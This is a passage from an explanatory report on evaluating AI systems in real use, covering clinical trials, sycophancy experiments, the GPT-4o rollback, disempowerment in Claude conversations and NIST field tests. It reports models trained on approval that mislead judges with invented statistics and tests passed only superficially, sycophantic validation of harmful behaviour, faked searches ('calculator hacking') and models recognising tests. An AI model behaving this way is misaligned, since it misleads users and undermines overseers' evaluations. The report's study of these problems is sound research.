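A few patients can also benefit greatly without changing the average much. One clinical officer told Michigan Public that the tool had helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist later confirmed. She believes she would otherwise have sent the child home. Agweyu and colleagues couldn't have detected a benefit that rare by comparing overall failure rates, and 14 days is too short to see most consequences of a missed heart defect.

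### A diagnostic AI tested without patients

In October 2026, Microsoft published much more impressive results in the journal *Science* for MAI-DxO, an AI system that makes diagnoses. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes the study, in which MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

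MAI-DxO had to ask for information, so this was a harder and more realistic test than an exam question with all the facts in it. The result is good evidence that AI can outperform doctors at working out a diagnosis from a case. But no patient had to describe the symptoms, understand the diagnosis or decide whether to act on it, and people using chatbots in the British trial lost most of the correct answers at those points. A patient may also be unable to answer even a well-chosen question.

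### When a strong model helps its user

Suppose a person follows a chatbot's advice in a share f of cases and otherwise relies on their own judgment. If they are equally likely to follow good and bad advice, then:

gain in accuracy = f × (accuracy of the advice - accuracy of the person without it)

In Bean and colleagues' trial, people chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, and the models alone did so about 56% of the time. If people had received advice as accurate as the models' own answers and followed it half the time, their accuracy would have risen by 6.5 points. If missing information had lowered the accuracy of the advice to 43%, they would have gained nothing, however often they followed it. A model with a higher exam score therefore helps people only if it also gives them better advice in conversation.

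The gain can be large when a model has much more knowledge than its user and the user knows how to handle the answer. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed set cases with or without a language model. Those with a model picked the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and those without one 32.4%. For a rare disease of the blood vessels, the rates were 85.3% with a model and 0% without. Participants in the British trial also worked from written cases, but the students, unlike them, had the training to see which details mattered and whether a suggestion was plausible.

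Users have less to gain from AI when they are already good at a task. The developers in METR's trial lost more time on the tasks they knew best, and some said their experience made it hard for AI to help. A stronger model can change that, as newer coding tools probably have.

Better decisions improve people's lives only when the outcome depends on the decision. In Kenya, treatment without AI succeeded for 98% of patients, so even a perfect adviser could have prevented only 20 failures per 1,000. Similarly, a chatbot can do little to change the outcome for most children with a fever. It can do the most good for the few who are seriously ill, but only if it asks the questions that reveal the illness and the parent acts on its advice.

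## Experiments in which people prefer answers that serve them badly

In several of the randomised trials, people's opinions of an AI system didn't match what it had done for them. Other experiments vary the answers to test whether people give higher ratings to ones that are less accurate or that lead them to worse decisions. If they do, even a sincere rating from a typical user can favour the system that serves users worse.

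### Confident errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to judge summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group rated overall quality from one to five, and another looked for ten kinds of error, such as repetition and false statements. Refusals to answer lowered the quality ratings most, much more than factual errors did.

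The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and themselves checked a sample of the answers. Crowd workers missed factual errors, especially in the authoritative answers. The cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than the models' ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter, but crowd workers thought they contained more.

An answer's assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with its quality rating. People may also perceive good answers as more assertive, so the correlation doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the ratings. Hosking and colleagues' comparison with their own checks is better evidence, although they acknowledge that those checks were not strictly unbiased.

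### Training for approval

If confident errors win approval, training on approval could make a model's errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. They trained both with rewards that imitated human approval, then paid people to judge answers from before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each question or ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

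| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions | Model trained on judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

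Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were barely more correct. After training, the first model supported wrong options with invented statistics and selective quotations. The second wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests a judge was likely to try. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed rewards caused the problem.

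The time limit probably made the judges easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. But a user who asks a chatbot about a long contract may not read the contract either.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy can mislead people without any false statements. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how sycophancy affects personal conflicts.

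The researchers first gave 11 models three sets of messages: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature. An automated judge recorded how often each model approved of the user's actions, leaving out answers that took no clear side.

The paper's headline figure is that models approved 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On the requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time and models about 87%, a gap of 48 points. Models also approved in 51% of the Reddit cases, where the human figure was zero by definition, and in 47% of the harmful ones. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

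Using only posts that readers had condemned exaggerates the contrast, because a second group would probably not have condemned them all, but Cheng and colleagues report that the result held with crowd workers' judgments as the baseline. Reddit's users also aren't necessarily better advisers than a chatbot. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked language models' advice above the forum's top-voted advice.

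A model's approval of a user's behavior can be hard to notice. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then compared approving replies with disapproving ones. In the first two, participants imagined that they were the person at fault in one of four Reddit dilemmas, read one reply and wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the effect of approval, compared with disapproval, on seven-point scales:

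| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply | Willingness to return to the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | -1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as from AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 | -1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | -0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

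In the live chats, approval lowered people's willingness to repair the conflict by about 10% and raised their belief that they were right by about 25%. They also trusted the approving chatbot more. In the written messages, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less but didn't weaken its influence.

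Each participant met only one kind of adviser, so these ratings don't show which one people would choose. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly about a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one agreeable, one neutral and one that challenged them. Most (54.6%) wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say they chose it because it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

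If the other two versions shared the remaining choices equally, the agreeable version would beat either of them 71% of the time, a lead of about 150 points on Arena's scale. Only 26 points separated Arena's first and tenth models in November 2026. A developer could therefore raise a model's score far more by making it flatter users than by improving it, at least in conversations about personal problems.

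Published comments have largely accepted the findings in *Science*. The social psychologist Anat Perry, who wrote the journal's accompanying commentary, *In defense of social friction* (2026), told Scientific American that chatbots' flattery "makes us feel good" (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*). *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to the journal, agrees that the experiments establish cause and effect and connects the result to a wider tension in how developers align AI systems.

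### Whether an apology is a benefit

The *Science* experiments can't show how much of the difference arose because approval made people less willing to apologise and how much because criticism made them more willing. They included no group without an adviser, and they had no neutral adviser because people often took neutral replies as approval. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared agreeable replies with neutral ones. After one conversation about a conflict, the agreeable chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that criticism accounts for part of the difference in the earlier experiments.

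Nobody heard the other side of the conflicts in the live chats, whereas readers had agreed on who was at fault in the imagined dilemmas. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts. Some participants presumably had nothing to apologise for. For example, someone whose colleague keeps taking credit for their work may do better to stand firm, and a disapproving chatbot would serve that person badly.

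A better test would use conflicts in which independent judges had heard both sides. If 60 of 100 users were mainly at fault, a chatbot that always disapproved would be right 60 times and one that always approved would be right 40 times. Neither would help users work out whether they were mainly at fault. Good advice would make the 60 more willing to apologise without having the same effect on the other 40. Researchers would also need to ask later whether people had apologised and whether it had helped, since the *Science* experiments measured only intentions straight after the advice.

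### Liking and wellbeing over several weeks

An answer that pleases someone once may not keep pleasing them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to openly friendly, by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal calculations. The friendliest versions joked, claimed to have emotions and expressed interest in a continuing relationship.

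In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead was 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed. A test based on single conversations would have correctly identified the more engaging versions but shown a lead almost three times as large as the one after a month.

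The effect on attachment, however, grew over the month. People felt sadder when conversations with the friendly versions ended, by 6 points on average. Yet the friendly versions had no detectable effect on loneliness and social connection, or on emotional health, where the margin of error was only 0.05 standard deviations either way.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they consider a sign of dependency. But they sorted people into four groups by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, so random, unrelated changes would put about 25% in each group. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

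Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. People in three groups each had 12 conversations with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had none. People consistently found the agreeable chatbot more helpful and more understanding. They also felt increasingly understood by it, whereas that feeling declined in the British trial, so the appeal of a pleasing chatbot doesn't always fade.

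Users of the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. Emotional wellbeing did not differ between the groups. The difference in satisfaction was small and came from an exploratory measure. The researchers also chose topics on which approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

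In a trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 75% of participants who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later reported following its advice, but their wellbeing did not improve as a result. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers checked two weeks after the conversation, and 60% had followed advice even on serious problems.

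Chatbots designed for a particular problem have had better results. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single chatbot session meant to change how people thought about a breakup. Among the 173 people who answered a questionnaire a month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 points in the control group. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), users of a wellbeing app reported more positive feelings than a control group after four and six weeks, though no fewer negative ones. They used the app 3.5 days a week on average, more than the two days the study required, so a system can be both appealing and good for its users.

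### Who decides what serves a person

Someone who wants sympathy after an argument may know what they are asking for. Overriding that choice because they ought to apologise would be paternalistic, and it would let a company or regulator decide how millions of people should handle their relationships. Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that ideal behaviour for a model varies with the person, the situation and the culture. But in *Science* they suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before a model's release, which would mean setting a standard for how much approval is too much.

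The objection that correcting people's errors overrides their wishes is weak when they are mistaken about the facts. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study earned more for spotting wrong answers, so approving a convincing error was a mistake by their own standards.

Cases are harder when a person's wishes conflict, for example when they want comfort tonight but also want to keep a friendship. Developers could then ask the person to judge the answer later, instead of judging it for them. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper on content recommendation, suggests showing people a summary of their past month's use and asking how well it fits their goals. Winecoff similarly argues in *Artificial Sweeteners* that developers should work with users to find out what serves the users' goals.

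### Ratings after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test of delayed ratings, in which 200 people shopped with a chatbot's help. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the products' features. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

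The researchers scored a purchase that lacked the required feature as -1 and no purchase as 0. For a suitable purchase:

value = lowest price of a suitable product/price paid

If the cheapest 8K television costs $800 and someone pays $1,000 for another one, the value is 0.8.

Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on ratings that took the outcome into account. Waiting for real outcomes would have made training slow, so a language model simulated the shoppers and the results of their purchases, and supplied both kinds of rating. Overselling can raise a shopper's expectations but can't change the simulated outcome, so a chatbot trained on the second kind of rating gains nothing from it.

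| Ratings used in training | Immediate rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regret | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | -0.16 |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

Anyone who collected only immediate ratings would have concluded that the two chatbots were equally good, even though the first had been claiming that products had features they lacked. However, the experiment's design favoured delayed ratings, because the researchers assigned the requirements, wrote the outcomes into the task and revealed them within minutes.

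After a personal conflict, a user who doesn't apologise won't find out what would have happened if they had. They may lose the friend and still believe they were right, especially if the chatbot helped to convince them. Without that information, their later judgment can be wrong, just as developers in METR's study misjudged how much time AI had saved them.

Questions about regret can also cover choices that have no correct answer. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report a five-day Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot. The researchers asked participants whether they regretted what they had told the chatbot, which a rating of its advice would not measure. Participants' views of the chatbot's usefulness and closeness changed more with repeated use than with whether it had personal information about them.

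Luck can distort ratings even when users give them later and are well informed. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 parents that their child's fever can wait until morning, and 980 of the children recover without treatment, so only 20 parents have reason to regret the advice. A more careful chatbot might ask further questions and send 100 of these families to hospital, including all 20 that needed to go. The other 80 might regret a wasted night, so counting regrets would favour the careless chatbot, with 20 regrets to the careful one's 80. Asking parents how much they regret the advice would give more weight to the 20 whose children were seriously ill.

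## Records and field tests of deployed AI systems

The shopping chatbot that learned to oversell existed only in an experiment, but in April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT, trained partly on users' immediate ratings, to about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an unusually detailed account of the tests that had not prevented its release.

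### The GPT-4o update

The update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including fresher data, adjustments to how the model used its memory of users, and a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness looked good before launch. The safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

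OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' unease alone justified holding back the update, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback showed that something was wrong. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

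### Why the tests missed the problem

The offline evaluations used to approve launches did not detect the problem because none of them measured sycophancy, and adding more questions about mathematics or coding would not have helped. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B test had a different weakness. It was a fair comparison, like a randomised trial, but it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks will probably do well on a test that counts them. The test correctly showed that users liked the model, but it couldn't show whether the model was good for them.

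The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. OpenAI reasonably concluded that it should have paid more attention to them, but one correct warning doesn't show how reliable such warnings are. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease about any particular one is weak evidence of a problem. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about an update.

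The thumbs reward is also only a likely cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison between versions trained with and without the new reward. The explanation is plausible because people in the experiments on sycophancy often preferred agreeable answers. OpenAI still considers the clicks useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several default personalities. A few days later it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even when the A/B tests looked good. It has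 since started to test new models before release by replaying real conversations.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The GPT-4o case shows that ratings from real users can mislead a company, but it doesn't show how often a deployed chatbot misleads its users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that it had misled users. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

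They looked for three ways a conversation might disempower someone. It might distort the person's view of reality, as when a chatbot agrees that strangers are spying on them. It might replace their moral judgment with the chatbot's, as when they ask whether their partner is a bad person and accept the answer. Or the person might have the chatbot do something important for them, such as write a message that ends a relationship.

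One language model filtered out conversations unrelated to these problems, such as purely technical ones. A second, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Other steps grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

Severe potential to distort users' view of reality was the most common of the three severe problems, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. It usually arose because the chatbot agreed too readily with the user's existing beliefs, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED", and seldom because it invented something. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 cases daily.

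The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with about 5% of those on health and under 1% of those on software development. Software made up about 40% of use, so the overall average mostly reflects conversations in which these problems are rare. A company that tracked only this average could miss a serious problem in relationship advice.

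### Thumbs-up for conversations that may mislead

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each type of conversation they calculated:

positivity rate = thumbs-up/(thumbs-up + thumbs-down)

For all three problems, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had above-average positivity rates. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it doesn't arise only because people enjoy some subjects, such as relationships, more than others, such as debugging.

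The rates differed more when the conversation contained signs that disempowerment had actually happened. The positivity rate was still above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their own values or judgment. The low rate for such actions is probably because the researchers often identified them by users' expressions of regret. Some users, for example, had sent a message that Claude drafted and then told it things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-down can therefore record a harm that the user has noticed, but a user who still holds a false belief has no reason to give one.

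Training directly on these clicks would risk rewarding disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a more typical reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would do the same. They wrote 360 prompts to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers the reward model scored highest. These were about as disempowering as the average answer. Training with broader rewards may therefore avoid the bias in the clicks without making answers less disempowering.

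### Potential, clicks and classifiers

The 0.076% figure measures potential, not actual harm. A parent who keeps asking a chatbot what to do about a child's fever, and does what it says, could count as handing over a decision. But the parent is well served if the child is seriously ill and the chatbot advises going to hospital. The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actions that users regretted in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret an action often don't return to tell the chatbot.

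The classifier's labels are uncertain. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Small error rates also matter more when a problem is rare. The classifier labelled about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) as severe. If it wrongly did so for 1 in every 2,000 harmless conversations, about 750 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

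Few people press feedback buttons, as Hong and colleagues found with a Chinese assistant, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose 1,000 conversations confirm a user's suspicions and another 1,000 question them, and 700 users in each group are satisfied:

| Conversations | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
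| Confirm suspicions | 4% | 2% | 28 | 6 | 82% |
| Question suspicions | 2% | 4% | 14 | 12 | 54% |

The positivity rates differ by 28 points, although users were equally satisfied with both kinds of conversation. The clicks in the Claude study could be similarly biased, in either direction. Those users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

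Changes in who gives feedback also make trends hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose during the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out at about that time, but the increase continued for months, which a new model alone wouldn't explain. Users may have become more willing to share personal troubles. Or, as the models improved, fewer people may have complained about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback.

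### The same prompt in a logged-in account

Benchmark testers usually send each question to a model through a programming interface, with no earlier conversation and no user account. People who open ChatGPT or Gemini use the model as part of a product. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) tested how much this difference changes the answers.

Researchers from Cornell Tech and Stanford recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users through Prolific. Each participant logged in to their own account, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants, and four were benchmark questions. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through their APIs.

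Answers to all nine recommendation prompts varied more in people's accounts than in the offline test. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of offline answers but only 35% of answers from accounts. For Patagonia, the clothing company, the figures were 91% and 37%. On one medical question from MMLU, the models gave all four possible answers across the accounts, a wider spread than in the offline test.

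Several features of a chatbot product could cause such differences:

- **Memory.** ChatGPT can store details about a user, and Gemini can draw on a person's search history. A chatbot that remembers a child's allergy to penicillin can give the parent safer advice. One that remembers how much the parent dislikes hospitals might be too quick to suggest waiting.
- **System prompts.** The company's standing instructions reach everyone who uses the app, but a tester who goes through the programming interface may not use them. OpenAI's Sunday-night repair shows how much they matter, since it reduced the sycophancy without retraining the model.
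- **Product settings.** Users can write their own instructions or choose a personality, and an app may also give the model tools such as web search.

Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate these causes. With its April update, OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

Different answers aren't always worse, since a vegetarian and a steak lover should get different restaurant recommendations. Variation is a clearer problem for the medical questions, which have one correct answer. But there were only two of them, and the researchers deliberately picked questions on which the models' answers already varied. The study therefore shows that personal accounts can change answers to such questions, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

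To get a larger sample, Wang and colleagues simulated ten users by adding old chat histories or user profiles to 514 MMLU questions. A single model's scores varied by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. The researchers conclude that personalisation could completely reorder such a ranking. That could happen only if personalisation affected some models more than others, because lowering every model's score by 3 points would leave the order unchanged.

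For 23% of the questions, adding a chat history led GPT-4o mini to give at least one answer that it had not given in ten offline runs. Some of those answers would probably have appeared in another ten offline runs, because the model's choices are partly random.

### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer can make offline tests more realistic by taking the prompts from its own records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. A program picks a random point in a real conversation and deletes the rest, and the unreleased model writes the next reply. Another model checks thousands of these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the same checker examines real conversations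 to test the forecast.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deception about the use of tools. For the model GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before checking what happened after its release.

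Replays correctly predicted whether the rate of forbidden content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble in the past, was right in 7 of the 13, about what guessing would achieve.

Predicting the exact rate was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The researchers also tried assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. Replays were more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but no more accurate overall, because many of the rates had barely changed. In the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially, replays were more accurate in 8.

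The largest error was in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a calculation while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors arose because the test set-up differed from the live product, rather than because users' questions had changed. This supports Wang and colleagues' argument that the product around a model affects its answers.

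Replays also reduce the risk that a model will recognise a test and behave differently. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete records of conventional tests, it identified at least 98.9% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays.

Sessions with AI agents are harder to replay because agents change files and contact other services, and a developer can't let an untested model do that on live systems. In another experiment, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools, using the original records and a copy of the code. A second model did no better than chance at telling real sessions from imitations.

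OpenAI now uses replays alongside other tests in its safety reviews before release. Replays could probably have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but only if the checker had tested for flattery or the search for new problems had found it. A replay also ends after one reply, so if the new model asks how much the child is drinking, the parent can't answer.

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With WildChat, the method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often about 64% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but not by much. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents this as a way for governments and independent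 researchers to test models under more realistic conditions.

### NIST's field tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to measure AI systems in use without access to companies' records. Its programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), tests each system in three ways. Testers run a fixed set of prompts, then other people try to make the system break its rules, and a third group uses it for ordinary tasks. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The tasks were planning a trip, planning a meal and learning about a television series without spoilers.

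Annotators read 508 of the conversations and answered questions about each, such as whether the application had broken a rule. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The fixed-prompt and field tests had five of the annotators' questions in common. Averaging the scores on those five gives:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Ordinary use by field testers |
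|---|---|---|
| A (trips) | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| B (television) | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| C (meals) | 6.3 | 2.8 |

Application A looked safer with the fixed prompts than with people, and application C looked much riskier. The meal prompts may explain the second result. They repeatedly requested hamburgers and hot dogs, whether for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy, for someone with coeliac disease, or with the instruction "the more raw, the better". People planning their own meals probably make fewer requests designed to draw out unsafe advice.

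These are only three examples, and NIST was still working on how to calculate the scores' uncertainty. The field testers also weren't end users. Their instructions began with "Suppose you want to plan a meal", and NIST calls the setting "pseudo-real world conditions". Afterwards they reported on a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the meal, which is less informative than whether they cooked it and whether it made anyone ill. ARIA's main contribution so far is to test the same application in several ways, so that evaluators can see where the results differ.

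### Guidance on automated benchmarks

In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to running benchmarks, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, also known as AI 800-2. The voluntary guide is mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. It covers three stages: deciding what to measure and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing transcripts of the tests.

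These practices would fix some of the faults that Bean and colleagues found in their review of 445 benchmarks, such as missing uncertainty estimates, but they can't make a benchmark measure something its designers left out. OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy because nobody had chosen to measure it before launch.

In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil rights and civil society groups asked NIST to recommend field tests for housing, health care and other high-stakes uses, and to require monitoring after release. The Alliance had followed the draft guidance to test whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas by race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the first stage of an evaluation, and that even a well-run test can miss the worst harms if its designers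 don't think of them then. People who checked the raw data by hand also found invented information and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running every task repeatedly. In the researchers' tests of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. A deployer who looked only at accuracy would have overestimated how much more reliable the newer models were.

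NIST has since begun work on measuring the effects of AI systems as well as their answers. In August 2026 it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which sets out a structured way to assess their real-world impact and outcomes.

### Obstacles to measuring real use

Privacy limits what anyone can learn from records. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that removing names may not make people anonymous, because the times and details of their activity can still identify them. Summaries protect people better but lose information. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether people who received bad advice later regretted it.

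Companies also control the data. OpenAI and Anthropic staff did much of the research on their own products' records, and outsiders can't repeat it with the same conversations. Both companies published results that reflect badly on their products, which is a reason to take the work seriously, but they chose what to look for and what to release. Rao and colleagues list competitive pressure among the barriers to monitoring, and note that companies may be legally unable to share activity logs without users' consent. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies give researchers anonymised user profiles or realistic artificial ones, which would avoid handing over the conversations.

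Some people calling for more field testing have commercial interests too. Chowdhury and Kumar argue in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* that companies should test AI products with real users before and after release. Chowdhury founded a company that is building the infrastructure for such tests.

Even complete records would lack a comparison group. If a user ends a relationship after Claude calls their partner "toxic", the record doesn't show whether the user would have left anyway. A/B tests have a comparison group, but they compare two versions of a chatbot, so they can't show whether either is better than a search engine or a phone call to a nurse.

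Finally, records exist only after people have used the system, so some users may be harmed before anyone measures the harm. OpenAI needed two days of monitoring to recognise the problem with GPT-4o, and by then the update had reached everyone. A slower release would have exposed fewer people. One-tenth of a percent of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time was 500,000 people, far more than needed to detect a doubling in a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 users.

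A company could get much better evidence from its existing A/B tests by asking about outcomes as well as counting clicks. For example, it could contact a random sample of parents, with their permission, a week after they asked its chatbot about a child's fever, and ask whether the child had needed treatment and whether the advice had delayed it. Some parents wouldn't reply and others would misremember, but the company would have assigned each parent a version of the chatbot at random.

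## Safety tests compared with the risks people face in use

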